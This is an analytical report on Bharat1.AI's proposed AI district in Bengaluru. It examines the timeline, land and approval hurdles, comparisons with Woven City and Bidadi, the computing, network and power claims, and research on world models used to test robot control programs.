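Bharat1.AI is very unlikely to finish its 70-acre district by February 2029. It might have one or two new buildings by then, but only if it already controls the land and has started on the approvals, and no published account reports either. The problem is the date rather than the size of the plan, which is ordinary for Bengaluru, where developers have built larger office campuses.

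In the press release that SMEStreet carried, the company promised only a wider testbed within 36 months, by February 2029. The published accounts give no date for the 70 acres, a figure that Anand treated as an upper limit. Soni mentioned 2029 to Deccan Herald, but as the year by which people could each be working with several agents and robots. Prospective lenders and tenants still need to know whether the buildings could exist by February 2029. In early December 2026, about 26 of the 36 months were left.

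### The size of a large office campus

The 70-acre site covers about 3.05 million square feet. With the planned 4 million square feet of floor space, its floor area ratio, a measure of building density, would be 1.3. If all the buildings had eight storeys, they would cover only about 16% of the ground, leaving plenty of room for roads and outdoor robot tests.

The planned 160 square feet per person is slightly more than in two of the three ordinary offices compared with the Superpark earlier, so the district's headcount is believable, unlike the Superpark's. But 160 square feet is enough for a desk and a share of the meeting rooms, not for a home as well. Anand describes the district as commercial research and development space, and no account gives a number of residents. Nearly everyone would therefore leave in the evening, so the word "city" overstates what is planned.

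Ecoworld, the office park whose rents served as a benchmark for the project's finances, is also a good comparison for size. According to Brookfield India REIT's *Ecoworld, Bengaluru*, it had 7.8 million square feet of completed space in 15 buildings on 48.1 acres in June 2026. Its floor area ratio is about 3.7, nearly three times that of the AI City. At Ecoworld's density, Bharat1.AI could fit its 4 million square feet on 25 acres. Bagmane Capital Tech Park, another campus on the city's Outer Ring Road, also has more space than the AI City would, with 6.2 million square feet in operation according to ICRA's *Bagmane Constructions Private Limited* (2025).

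The average building at Ecoworld has about 520,000 square feet, almost the same as the Superpark. The AI City would need eight buildings of that size to reach 4 million square feet, or seven more if the Superpark counts towards that total. The published accounts are unclear on whether it does.

The low density is a little odd because land in Bengaluru's technology districts is expensive, and developers there usually build as much floor space as the rules allow. Bharat1.AI may want the open ground for testing, or it may be considering cheaper land further out. The 70 acres and 4 million square feet may also be rough figures that no architect has yet checked against each other.

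### The missing site

The company has not said where the 70 acres are, and descriptions of the location differ. Anand calls the Superpark the core of the future district, which would put the new buildings around RGA Techpark. Entrepreneur India places the district "in the heart of Bengaluru's technology corridor", which could mean almost anywhere in the east of the city. Much of the land along the nearer part of Sarjapur Road already has offices and apartments on it, so a buyer would struggle to find a single 70-acre site there. A site further out would be easier to assemble, but the Superpark would then not be physically at the district's centre.

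Some of the 70 acres could be land under existing office parks. The Kupendra family already has a large property business, and Bharat1.AI created the Superpark by repurposing a finished building. If it did the same with neighbouring blocks, it could reach a good part of the 4 million square feet without new construction. This is the only quick way to create a large district, but much of the "new" AI City would then be office space that Bengaluru already had.

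### The steps before construction

A developer starting from bare land has to get through several stages, and most of them leave a public record.

| Step | Where a record would appear | What published accounts report |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or assembling the land | Kaveri, Karnataka's system for registering property deeds; Bhoomi, its farmland records | No site, seller or survey number |
| Permission to use the land for offices | The local planning authority's master plan; for farmland, a conversion order from the district administration | No zoning change or conversion order |
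| Environmental clearance | PARIVESH, the national government's clearance portal | No application |
| Building approval | The city corporation or planning authority that covers the site | No plan or permit |
| Power and water | The electricity company BESCOM and the water board BWSSB; tenders for substations and pipes | No connection or tender |
| Construction | Commencement and occupancy certificates; satellite images | No start on a site |

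None of these accounts cites a search of the registers, so it is unclear whether the registers contain anything about the project. Ordinary planning applications rarely make the news, and a developer still negotiating for land has good reason to keep quiet, since sellers who hear of a $650 million project will ask for higher prices. A search is the obvious next check for anyone with money at stake.

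The land records are the hardest to use. Deeds and farmland entries are filed by property, so a searcher generally needs a village and a survey number, and Bharat1.AI has published neither. The buyer on the deed might also be a family company or one created for the purchase, rather than Bharat1.AI.

If the site is farmland, the owner normally needs a conversion order before building offices on it. If the master plan reserves the site for homes or a green belt, the owner also needs a zoning change, which is slower and less certain. A plot already zoned for offices would avoid most of this, so the choice of site could change the timetable by about a year.

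The environmental clearance is the best place for an outsider to start, because the project is too large to avoid it and the portal lists projects by name. India's Environmental Impact Assessment Notification of 2006 requires clearance for buildings with 20,000 square metres or more of built-up area. Projects of 150,000 square metres or more count as townships or area developments, and their developers have to submit a full environmental assessment. The government has amended the notification many times, but the AI City's 4 million square feet, or about 372,000 square metres, is two and a half times the higher threshold. Even one new building the size of the Superpark, at about 46,000 square metres, would need the simpler form of clearance.

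Even if nobody objects, finishing the full assessment in eight months would be quick, and the developer can't begin building until the clearance arrives. The state authority first sets out what the developer must study. Consultants then collect data on air, water, noise and traffic, usually over at least one season of about three months, and write the report. Under the notification, an expert committee then has 60 days to appraise the project, and the authority has 45 days to decide.

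Building approval also depends on the location. The Superpark is inside the city, while a site near Sarjapura town would come under a different planning authority. The project's absence from Karnataka's real estate register would prove nothing, because the register exists mainly to protect buyers, and a company that builds offices to lease generally doesn't have to register.

Water for the offices should be manageable. At the 45 litres a day per office worker set out in India's building code, 25,000 people would use about 1.1 million litres a day, not counting water for cooling computers. The power connection is harder to judge because it depends mostly on how much computing equipment the company installs, which it has not disclosed. If the district needed its own substation, a tender for it would be useful evidence that the project was progressing.

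A project this expensive might also appear in the state government's investment approvals. Karnataka has a committee under the chief minister that considers investments above Rs 500 crore, and the AI City's reported $650 million is about Rs 6,150 crore. A developer who wants public land, tax concessions or help with permits would normally apply to the committee, though one with private land could proceed without it. Newspapers usually report what the committee approves.

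### Fitting the steps into 26 months

If Bharat1.AI already owned a suitable site with the right zoning and began its environmental application in December 2026, work could begin in August 2027, assuming the clearance took eight months and the building approval ran alongside it. That would leave 18 of the 36 months for construction. A large office block in India typically takes two years or more to build and fit out, so even the first one would probably not open until the second half of 2029.

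The company would have the full 26 months for construction if it applied for clearance earlier in 2026, or if an older clearance already covers the site. That is enough time for a couple of buildings. Contractors could put up all seven or eight at once by working on several blocks in parallel, but the company would need all of the money at the start. It would also have to find tenants for the whole district at the same time, with its first building probably still mostly empty. Building in the stages described earlier would avoid these problems but take longer.

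If the company has yet to buy the land, February 2029 is out of reach for any new building of this size.

### Toyota's Woven City

Woven City, near Mount Fuji in Japan, is the closest existing place to the district Bharat1.AI describes, where a private company tests vehicles, robots and services on people who live and work there. The site, in the city of Susono, was a car factory that the Toyota group was about to close, so Toyota did not have to look for land. Toyota announced the project in January 2020, broke ground in February 2021, completed the first phase of buildings in October 2024 and opened the district in September 2025.

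Toyota opened the first phase of its city five years and eight months after announcing the project. That phase covers 47,000 square metres, or about 12 acres. Toyota expected around 360 people to live there, beginning with its own employees and their families, and about 2,000 to live in the finished city. In 2020 it described a 175-acre site, but by 2025 it gave the total area as 294,000 square metres, or about 73 acres, which is close to the AI City's 70.

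Toyota uses the district to test its e-Palette, an electric shuttle designed for automated driving, and Guide Mobi, a small vehicle that leads driverless shared cars to the people who booked them. It laid out separate streets for pedestrians, slow personal vehicles and automated traffic, and an underground passage where robots can move goods sheltered from the weather. Among the other companies testing products and ideas there, the air-conditioning maker Daikin is working on pollen-free rooms, the drinks company DyDo on new kinds of vending machine, and the coffee company UCC on how coffee affects concentration and creativity.

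On Toyota's timetable, Bharat1.AI would open a first phase of about 11 acres in the autumn of 2031. Toyota took 44 months from breaking ground to complete the buildings on 12 acres, and Bharat1.AI has allowed 36 months for the entire 70-acre project. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bharat1.AI, since Toyota built homes and an underground street, which are more complex than office blocks, and did much of the work during a pandemic. But Toyota also had a site, a great deal of money and no need to find tenants before it could borrow.

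### Bidadi, the other AI city near Bengaluru

The Karnataka government's planned township at Bidadi, officially called the Greater Bengaluru Integrated Township, is a separate project 35 to 40 kilometres from Bengaluru. Hirehalli (2026), in *What is the Greater Bidadi Integrated Township*, traces it to 2006, when Karnataka proposed five satellite towns around the city. The state approved the developer DLF as its partner in 2007, but DLF withdrew and the plan stalled until D.K. Shivakumar, now the chief minister, revived it in 2023.

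Kava and Karunakaran report in *Bidadi farmers resist AI city land acquisition after years under red zone* that farmers in Bidadi could neither sell their land nor build on it for nearly twenty years, because the state had reserved it for a township that was never built.

Published figures for the area range from about 7,400 to 9,600 acres, partly because some include lakes and other water. The Realty Today lists 6,731 acres of private land, 750 acres of government land and 1,012 acres of water. The first two add up to 7,481 acres, the figure in most official decisions, and the water brings the total to 8,493, which some outlets round up to 9,000. The plan sets aside 2,000 acres, about a quarter of the land, for AI companies and other technology firms. The rest is for housing, offices, parks and roads.

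The cost estimate is also unsettled. The Realty Today put it at more than Rs 20,000 crore ($2.1 billion), funded mostly by bank loans with state guarantees. Oneindia reported that the state cabinet had approved a cost of Rs 18,133 crore ($1.9 billion), with a state guarantee of Rs 7,500 crore.

Compensation could push the project over either budget. In June 2026 the state was offering Rs 2.30 crore ($243,000) an acre, according to The Pioneer's *No forced land takeover for GBIT project* (2026). By August, Shivakumar had raised the offer to more than Rs 3 crore, or half of the developed land for farmers who preferred plots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bidadi AI City Project to Transform Bengaluru’s South, Says DK Shivakumar* (2026). Paying every private owner in cash would cost over Rs 20,000 crore, more than the approved cost of the whole township. The state therefore needs many farmers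 to choose land, which would leave it with less land to sell.

Many farmers don't want either. The News Minute's *Bidadi Township* counts more than 10,000 farmers who stand to lose land. Sridharan met a 72-year-old owner of two acres who said he had nowhere to go and no plans to leave. In a letter covered by The South First's *BY Vijayendra seeks Rahul Gandhi’s intervention* (2026), B.Y. Vijayendra, who heads the opposition BJP in Karnataka, alleged that the government had ignored more than 3,500 written objections and held no public hearing. Opinion in the villages is divided, though. Officials had earlier claimed that 70% of landowners consented, and residents demonstrated both for and against the project when the government issued a second batch of notices in July.

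Shivakumar has said that the process is entirely voluntary, but the legal steps look less so. A final notification identifies land that the state intends to acquire, and the government has now issued them for almost the whole area: about 518 acres in June, 4,940 acres in July and another 1,895 acres on 30 October. The July figure is the sum of the four villages in ThePrint's *Karnataka issues second phase of land acquisition notifications for GBIT project* (2026). The October notice names 3,271 landowners. The government had set up a review committee on 8 August and given it 30 days, according to ThePrint's *Karnataka govt forms committee to examine Bidadi township*. In The News Minute's *Karnataka issues final land acquisition notification for Greater Bengaluru township*, a farmers' representative complained that the October notice came out before the committee had reported, and alleged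 that officials had pressed farmers to accept compensation.

In July the Karnataka High Court dismissed a public-interest case against the acquisition, saying it could not examine the merits of the scheme, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka HC dismisses PIL challenging land acquisition for Bidadi township project*. But the court also held that the state can't take the land until it has fixed proper compensation, as Hruthin (2026) reported in the Kannada-language newspaper Kannada Prabha on 4 August. Karnataka's governor has suggested moving the township to unused land that the state had allotted to a highway project. Gowda's *Bidadi Township Controversy* describes this as a way to displace fewer farmers.

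The official timetable, which The Realty Today set out before most of this happened, has slipped badly.

| Stage at Bidadi | Official plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary notice | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| Final notices | December 2025 | June to October 2026 |
| First compensation payments | January to February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Developed plots handed over | 2027 | Still to come |
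| Township complete | 2028 | Tender for the master plan issued in June 2026 |

The last row matters most. In June 2026, the state was advertising for a consultant to draw up the master plan and project report (Adnal, 2026, *Bidadi AI City Moves Ahead Despite Protests, GBDA Floats ₹26-Crore Tender*). That was twenty years after the first proposal and about two years before the planned completion. With the master plan still unwritten at that point, the township cannot be built by 2028.

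Bharat1.AI's task is much easier in some ways, because it needs less than a hundredth of the land and can buy from willing sellers instead of using the state's powers. But a private buyer can't compel anyone to sell, so one owner in the middle of the site can delay the rest of the project.

If Bharat1.AI asked the state to acquire the land, it would face the same disputes, and a court could throw out the acquisition. Bhardwaj reports in *SURYANAGAR, 4th PHASE LAND ACQUISITION CONTINUES DESPITE HIGH COURT QUASHING IT* that in August 2026 the High Court threw out the acquisition of 1,938 acres for a housing project in Anekal taluk, the administrative area that includes Sarjapura town.

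The land price at Bidadi also sets a rough lower limit for the district. At Rs 3 crore an acre, 70 acres would cost Rs 210 crore ($22 million), which a $650 million project could easily afford. But that price is for farmland well outside the city, and land would cost many times more in the technology corridor where Entrepreneur India places the district.

### Is it the first?

Bharat1.AI's claim to be building the world's first "humanity-centric" AI city is weak, even with that qualifier. Toyota announced Woven City six years earlier and had people living there before Bharat1.AI existed. From early on, Toyota described it as a "human-centered city" and a "living laboratory", and Soni used almost the same words as the second phrase to describe the AI City in Entrepreneur India. Woven City's automated vehicles and robots are what Bharat1.AI calls physical AI, even if the project is more about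 mobility than AI.

The Karnataka government was already promoting Bidadi as India's first AI-powered city in 2025. That claim is also doubtful, since the deputy chief minister, G. Parameshwara, told reporters in June that the project "is not being undertaken specifically for AI hubs" and that its main purpose is to relieve Bengaluru. Sarvam, which builds AI models for Indian languages, also announced its plan before Bharat1.AI did. In January 2026 it signed an agreement with Tamil Nadu for a Rs 10,000 crore ($1.1 billion) park in the Chennai region, which *Tamil Nadu–Sarvam AI MoU* (Manoj, 2026) calls India's first full-stack sovereign AI park. Like Bharat1.AI, Sarvam had not named a site when it announced its plan. The planned AI cities at Lucknow and Kochi are each several times larger than Bharat1.AI's district.

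In June 2026, a headline in Punjabi Jagran, a Punjabi-language news outlet, called a project in Rio de Janeiro the world's first AI city, four months after Indian outlets had given Bengaluru a similar title. Opening India's first working district for testing agents and robots would still be a real achievement, and Bharat1.AI could do it if it gets a site, because Bidadi has no master plan and the company at least has a building.

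## Whether the computing, network and power claims add up

The Superpark can work as an office whose tenants rent computing elsewhere, and a 400-gigabit-per-second link would serve them well. Some of the other claims fail on simple arithmetic. A signal cannot travel to the main cloud providers' Indian data centres and back within a millisecond, and storing an exabyte of data a year could cost more than the district would earn in rent. Small nuclear reactors could not supply the AI City by 2029.

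### What each kind of AI work needs

The memory a model needs sets the minimum number of GPUs. Running a model usually takes about two bytes of memory for each parameter. Training it, or fine-tuning all of it, takes about 16, because the computer also has to store a correction for each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so engineers have to split models that need more than that across several GPUs.

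Indian developers are planning AI models of very different sizes. NeuroDX, the Superpark tenant, has built MANAS-1 and plans a model with 20 billion parameters. BharatGen, a research consortium led by IIT Bombay, is aiming for a trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Memory to run it | Memory to train it | H100s needed to hold it in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANAS-1 | 400 million | 0.8 gigabytes | 6.4 gigabytes | 1 |
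| NeuroDX's planned model | 20 billion | 40 gigabytes | 320 gigabytes | 4 |
| BharatGen's target | 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 16 terabytes | 200 |

For large models, speed matters more than memory. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word, or piece of a word, in the data. With a trillion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text, 200 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would need about 36 years. BharatGen has secured 13,640 of them, according to Analytics India Magazine, which would bring the time down to about six months. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word, which makes training much cheaper.)

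Fine-tuning can take fewer GPUs than the table shows. Developers often leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of added parameters, so one or two GPUs can be enough for a 20-billion-parameter model. The number of GPUs needed for inference depends mostly on how many people use the model at once.

Power demand grows with the number of GPUs. Industrial Automation India reported that the Indian energy company AM Group plans a computing hub in Uttar Pradesh with about 500,000 chips and one gigawatt of capacity. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, BharatGen's GPUs would need about 27 megawatts. A server with eight GPUs would need 16 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

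Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Air conditioning can cool a few servers, but the densest clusters need liquid cooling, which Yotta plans for its GPU cluster, according to Voice&Data's *India strengthens AI sovereignty with major Nvidia partnerships*. Large sites can also use a lot of water. W.Media's *Karnataka plans three sustainable data center parks* describes a 500-megawatt park near Hoskote, just east of Bengaluru, that would receive 60 million litres of treated water a day. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt data centre would use 1.2 million litres a day, slightly more than the AI City's 25,000 office workers would use.

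### How many GPUs the Superpark could hold

In its press release, Bharat1.AI called the campus "purpose-built for high-density compute and simulation". That is doubtful, since the Superpark occupies space in an existing office park. The company may have upgraded the power and cooling, but it has not described any such work.

An office building of 500,000 square feet typically has a few megawatts of electricity, most of it for air conditioning, lights and office equipment. If the company reserved one megawatt for computers, it could run about 500 GPUs, or 20 for each of the 25 startups there in April. That would be plenty for fine-tuning and training small models, but it is less than 4% of the number BharatGen has secured. The large-scale training that The Hans India describes would therefore have to happen elsewhere.

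The building's sanctioned load, the maximum power that the electricity company BESCOM has agreed to supply, would limit the number of GPUs. The sanctioned load would be more useful to a prospective tenant than anything Bharat1.AI has published about computing.

### Renting GPUs from Neysa

Neysa, one of the Superpark's partners, owns GPUs in data centres and rents them out. A startup in any office can send its data to Neysa's machines, train a model there and download the finished model, so the partnership benefits tenants only if it includes lower prices or reserved GPUs. *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* names Neysa as a partner but doesn't mention lower prices or reserved GPUs.

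Neysa was still small when the partnership began. In February 2026 it had about 1,200 GPUs in operation, shared among all its customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Blackstone Leads $600 Million Funding Round in AI Cloud Startup Neysa*. It has since grown, and Rediff's *Nokia Secures Deal To Boost Neysa's AI Infrastructure In India* (2026) reports that a cluster of AMD's MI350X GPUs was running in Mumbai by 1 December. A much larger project in Hyderabad, with 25,000 GPUs and 400 megawatts, was at the memorandum of understanding stage in 2025, according to Evertiq's *NTT signs MoU to set up $1.2B AI data centre cluster*.

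*ClusterMAX 2.0*, an independent test by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, rated Neysa's service bronze, the lowest grade it directly recommends. The testers judged the platform weaker on security and ease of use than its international competitors. Customers logged in with a username and password, and staff filtered internet addresses by hand. The test came before the new Mumbai cluster, and Neysa may have fixed some of these problems, but a tenant with patients' brain recordings should still ask about them.

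Renting also depends on supply. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero". That refers to the world market, and prices and waiting times in India may differ, but a startup without a reservation could easily find nothing to rent. If Bharat1.AI has reserved a block of GPUs for its tenants, that could be the best reason to move in. Forrester's *India's AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test* argues that Indian companies have lacked reliable computing more than talent or ideas.

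Startups can also get GPU time from the government, which had given 237 projects a total of 9.3 million subsidised hours by August 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, or four or five GPUs running for a year. NeuroDX used this programme for MANAS-1, and startups can apply without having a desk in the Superpark.

### The 400-gigabit link

Bharat1.AI's claim of a 400-gigabit connection is believable, because the network company Lightstorm, another partner, sells such links as a standard product. BTW Media's *Lightstorm and the fibre bargain behind India's AI racks* describes links of 10, 100 and 400 gigabits per second between more than 120 data centres, along with private connections to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

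Lightstorm's 400-gigabit links run between data centres, though, and the Superpark is an office building. Someone has to lay or lease fibre from the building to the nearest connected data centre, and no account reports whether anyone has. BTW Media also reports that Lightstorm's on-demand cloud connections range from 10 megabits to 100 gigabits per second. "Up to 400 Gbps" may therefore be the capacity of the building's main line, with less available to any one cloud.

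A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so the full link, at 400 gigabits per second, would move it in 20 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for a good office line, the transfer takes two hours and 13 minutes. These figures fit Inc42's statement that the link cuts transfers "from hours to seconds". Inc42 prints the speed as "400 GBps", which means gigabytes per second, eight times as fast. This is almost certainly a slip, because the press release gives the speed in gigabits.

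Few of the present tenants can need that much capacity. If the 60,000 hours of brain recordings behind MANAS-1 had 19 channels, each with 256 two-byte readings a second, they would total about 2.1 terabytes. The full link would transfer them in 42 seconds. The ordinary office line would take under five hours, which is tolerable for a one-time transfer. Teams that record video from robots every day would benefit far more from the full link. Shared equally among 10,000 people, it would give each of them 40 megabits per second, about the speed of a modest home connection.

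The link is also too slow to make the building part of a distant training cluster. In a typical H100 cluster, each GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection, because the GPUs constantly exchange corrections to the model during training. The whole campus would share a link with the capacity of one such connection. That is plenty for delivering data and collecting results, but engineers would still have to run large training jobs inside one data centre or across sites with far faster links.

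### Latency below one millisecond

Latency is the delay before data starts to arrive, and engineers usually measure it as the time a signal takes to travel there and back. A link that carries more data per second doesn't shorten it much, because the signal still has to cover the same distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip can cover at most about 100 kilometres of cable in each direction.

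The large cloud providers' main Indian data centres are much further from Bengaluru. India Smart Grid Forum's *Powering India's Mega AI Campuses* (2026) lists big Amazon and Microsoft sites in Hyderabad. The two companies' other Indian cloud regions are further away than Hyderabad, except Microsoft's in Chennai.

| City | Cloud computing there | Straight-line distance from Bengaluru | Shortest possible round trip |
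|---|---|---|---|
| Chennai | Microsoft | 290 km | 2.9 milliseconds |
| Hyderabad | Amazon, Microsoft | 500 km | 5 milliseconds |
| Mumbai | Amazon, Google, Neysa's new cluster | 840 km | 8.4 milliseconds |
| Delhi | Google | 1,740 km | 17.4 milliseconds |

Real delays are longer, since cables don't run straight and network equipment adds time. The claim fails even if it counts only one direction, because light needs about 1.5 milliseconds to reach Chennai. Inc42's version, under a millisecond to "all AI clouds", is physically impossible if "clouds" means the computers that do the work.

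The company may mean the delay to a connection point. Cloud companies accept customers' private lines at data centres in many cities, and a Bengaluru office could reach a local one in well under a millisecond. The data would then continue to Hyderabad or Mumbai at the usual speed. Sacra, a company research service, places part of Neysa's capacity in Bengaluru, so the claim could also be literally true for some of Neysa's GPUs.

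It could become true more widely if Karnataka attracts data centres. The planned Hoskote park is only about 20 kilometres from the Superpark in a straight line. In July 2026 the chief minister said the state was considering green AI data centres near Bengaluru and on the coast (Rao, 2026, *Google launches new AI initiatives as Karnataka pushes for green data centres*).

For most tenants the difference hardly matters. Starting ten milliseconds late has no practical effect on a week-long training run, and a chatbot usually takes far longer than that to produce its first word. Delays matter more for robots and vehicles. A car at 40 kilometres an hour moves 11 centimetres in ten milliseconds, and an unreliable connection could delay a command by much more, so engineers normally use an on-board computer to handle braking and balance.

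### An exabyte a year

Entrepreneur India reported a forecast of one exabyte of data for the finished AI City. Spread evenly over a year, that is about 32 gigabytes, or 254 gigabits, per second. Sending all of it to outside clouds would use 63% of a 400-gigabit link. For each of the 25,000 people, it is 40 terabytes a year, or about 110 gigabytes a day.

Office work produces far less than that, so nearly all of it would have to come from sensors. The rates below are rough assumptions for typical equipment. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure distances and produce a three-dimensional picture.

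| Equipment | Assumed data rate | Number needed for an exabyte a year |
|---|---|---|
| HD camera, compressed video, running all the time | 4 megabits per second | 63,000 |
| 4K camera, compressed video, running all the time | 16 megabits per second | 16,000 |
| Lidar unit, running all the time | 250 megabits per second | 1,000 |
| Robot or test vehicle with several sensors, 8 hours a day for 250 days | 800 megabits per second | 1,400 |

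Street cameras alone wouldn't be enough to produce an exabyte a year, because even at 4K that would take almost 230 cameras per acre. But Soni has spoken of thousands of robots, and 1,400 of them recording nearly everything could produce that much. The figure is therefore possible for the finished district if it gets that many robots. At the Superpark, fifty such robots would produce about 36 petabytes a year, less than 4% of an exabyte.

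Robots that work only in office hours would also strain the network, because they would produce over 1,100 gigabits per second while running, nearly three times the link's capacity. The company would have to store data on site and send it later, or buy more capacity. Buying more capacity should be the easier option by the time the AI City exists.

Storage is the expensive part. Large cloud companies have generally charged around two cents a month to keep a gigabyte ready for use. At that price, an exabyte costs $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, more than four times the $53 million in rent that a full AI City would collect. A second year's data would double the bill. Archive storage can cost less than a tenth as much, but retrieving the data is slower and usually costs extra, a drawback for a team that trains models on it repeatedly.

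The company could buy its own hard drives. At an assumed $25 a terabyte, the drives to store one copy of an exabyte would cost $25 million, about what the district would have left from its rental income after running costs. Heavy buying by data centres may well have pushed prices above that in 2026. Servers, electricity and a second copy would add to the cost, and the company would have to repeat the purchase for each new exabyte.

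A sensible operator would throw most of the data away. Hours of video of an empty corridor teach a model very little, and robotics teams commonly keep the unusual moments and discard the rest. If Bharat1.AI kept 1%, it would have 10 petabytes a year, which would cost about $2.4 million at cloud prices. The number that matters for research is how much data the company would keep, but it has forecast only how much the city would generate.

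### Solar power and small nuclear reactors

The AI City has also become associated with solar power and small nuclear reactors, but the origin of this claim is unclear. The press release in IT Voice names no power source, and The Hans India, Entrepreneur India and *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* don't mention solar panels or reactors. The closest they come is Entrepreneur India's word "sustainable" and Nuspark's hope of supplying the city's energy. The claim deserves very little weight until Bharat1.AI publishes a plan with a site, a supplier and a capacity.

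Solar power on the site is feasible but could meet only a small part of the demand. If all the buildings had eight storeys, their roofs would cover about 500,000 square feet. Panels on 70% of that area would produce roughly 10 gigawatt-hours a year in Bengaluru's climate. The offices would use about 56 gigawatt-hours a year, assuming 150 kilowatt-hours per square metre annually, so the panels would supply about a sixth of that. A 10-megawatt data centre running all year would need another 88 gigawatt-hours.

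The company could buy solar power from elsewhere, as Karnataka intends to do for Hoskote with electricity from the solar park at Pavagada. It would still need another source or stored energy at night. AM Group plans to combine solar with wind and pumped storage for its round-the-clock supply in Uttar Pradesh, according to AAP. Pumped storage uses spare electricity to pump water uphill and recovers much of that energy when the water flows back down.

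Nuclear power is a much more distant prospect, although India's SHANTI law, passed in December 2025, ended the government's monopoly of about 60 years. Kalaari's *Nuclear Goes Private* (2026), a venture capital firm's newsletter, explains that private companies can now build, own and operate plants. The law limits an operator's liability for an accident to between Rs 100 crore ($11 million) and Rs 3,000 crore ($317 million), depending on the reactor's size, and gives the nuclear regulator a statutory basis. The government keeps control of sensitive work such as reprocessing spent fuel.

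India doesn't yet have a small reactor that a company could order for a business district. World Nuclear News' *Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh proposed for first Indian SMRs* describes 200-megawatt and 55-megawatt designs from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the government's main nuclear laboratory. The proposed sites are in two other states. The government has set aside Rs 20,000 crore ($2.1 billion) to have at least five small reactors working by 2033, four years after Bharat1.AI's 36-month timeline ends.

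Ordering a small reactor from a foreign supplier would be faster but would still miss the date. Kalaari, which has reason to be optimistic because it wants to invest in nuclear startups, estimates that building a small reactor takes three to five years. A reactor ordered in December 2026 would therefore produce power in December 2029 at the earliest, even if choosing a site and getting a licence took no time. Google, with a far larger budget, signed its agreement for small reactors in the United States in 2024 and expects the power by 2035.

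The site is also unsuitable for a reactor. Even the 55-megawatt design would produce more than eight times the offices' average demand of about 6.4 megawatts. At India's large nuclear plants, nobody may live within about a kilometre of the reactor, and the whole 70-acre site has roughly the area of a circle with a radius of 300 metres. Regulators may accept smaller exclusion zones for small reactors, but a developer would struggle to justify putting a reactor among 25,000 office workers when the district could buy nuclear power from a distant plant through the grid.

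## What the city is meant to test, and on whom

Bharat1.AI wants a whole district so that it can record ordinary activity there and test agents and robots among real people. Recent research supports part of this plan. World models can now rank the programs that control robots almost as well as real trials can, at least for robots handling objects. But the company hasn't published a test, a pass mark or a result. Linking agents to Aadhaar could show who owns an agent, but it wouldn't make the agent behave better. The company would also need a lawful way to record everyone who walks past.

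### The company's argument

In the press release that IT Voice published, the company argued that "fragmented internet-scale data alone" is a poor foundation for robots and autonomous systems, and that data from real surroundings would be better. It concluded that developers need to test these systems in a realistic place before wide use.

Soni went further in the May keynote, calling large language models "not foundational at all" because they do very well at some tasks and fail at others, Entrepreneur India reported. This objection is now weak for software agents. General models already carry out long programming and research tasks, and their developers don't rely on internet data alone. After training a model on text and images, largely from the web, developers train it on tasks where it earns a reward for succeeding. Models' uneven ability is still a problem, but it isn't obvious how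 a district full of sensors would fix it for an agent that works on a computer.

The objection is stronger for robots. A web video of someone lifting a mug shows the hand and the mug, but not the grip force or motor commands a robot would need. Internet data is still a useful start. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared a world model built from many robots' demonstrations with Wan2.2, a general video model fine-tuned on robot tasks. The general model followed the broad trend in the robots' success rates, with an average error of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the specialised model. Robot data therefore seems to help a lot, though the two models may differ in other ways.

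It is less clear that a district's data would help, because the content of the recordings matters more than the amount. Robots in training data usually succeed, so a world model can learn to predict success too often. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models showed robots completing grasps that had actually failed. Extra training on what would have happened if the robot had moved differently reduced the error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model that learned from failures and from people's interactions with objects.

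This suggests that Bharat1.AI should record dropped parcels, near misses and blocked paths, along with what the robot was doing at the time. Cameras on lamp posts would capture many pedestrians but no robot commands.

### How a world model replaces a real trial

Developers train a world model for robots on recordings that pair what a robot sensed with what it did. The model learns to use one moment in a recording and the robot's next movement to predict the images that follow.

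*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes how researchers use the finished world model to test robot control programs, called policies. Each test starts from a real image. The policy chooses a movement, the world model predicts the next image, and the policy responds to that image as if it were real. This repeats until the attempt ends, and a person or another AI model judges whether the robot finished the task. Researchers test several policies this way and calculate the correlation between predicted and real success rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

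Recent correlations are close to that. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight policies, measured against a leaderboard of real-world trials. The exercise took 100 H100 GPU-hours, or about 13 hours on one eight-GPU server, so the Superpark could easily host this kind of research. The correlation improved when the researchers used more trials across a wider variety of places and tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.983 for six policies, each run in the same 90 real sessions, with GPT-5 judging the predicted videos. The world model in *PrimeSim* ranked eight policies perfectly, but the researchers checked it against a conventional simulator, not real robots.

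A world model's scores can correlate strongly with real results and still be seriously wrong. If the model added 15 points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be 1. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, but its world model's scores were slightly higher than the real ones. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they really were, although the researchers made only five real attempts for each combination of task and policy.

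*WorldFailBench* (2026) describes a more worrying case for safety testing, in which a world model kept predicting success even though the robot's actual success rate collapsed when researchers moved a basket. The fine-tuned Wan2.2 made the opposite error in the *PrimeSim* comparison, underrating the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Because errors can go in both directions, a tester can't correct the scores by subtracting a standard amount.

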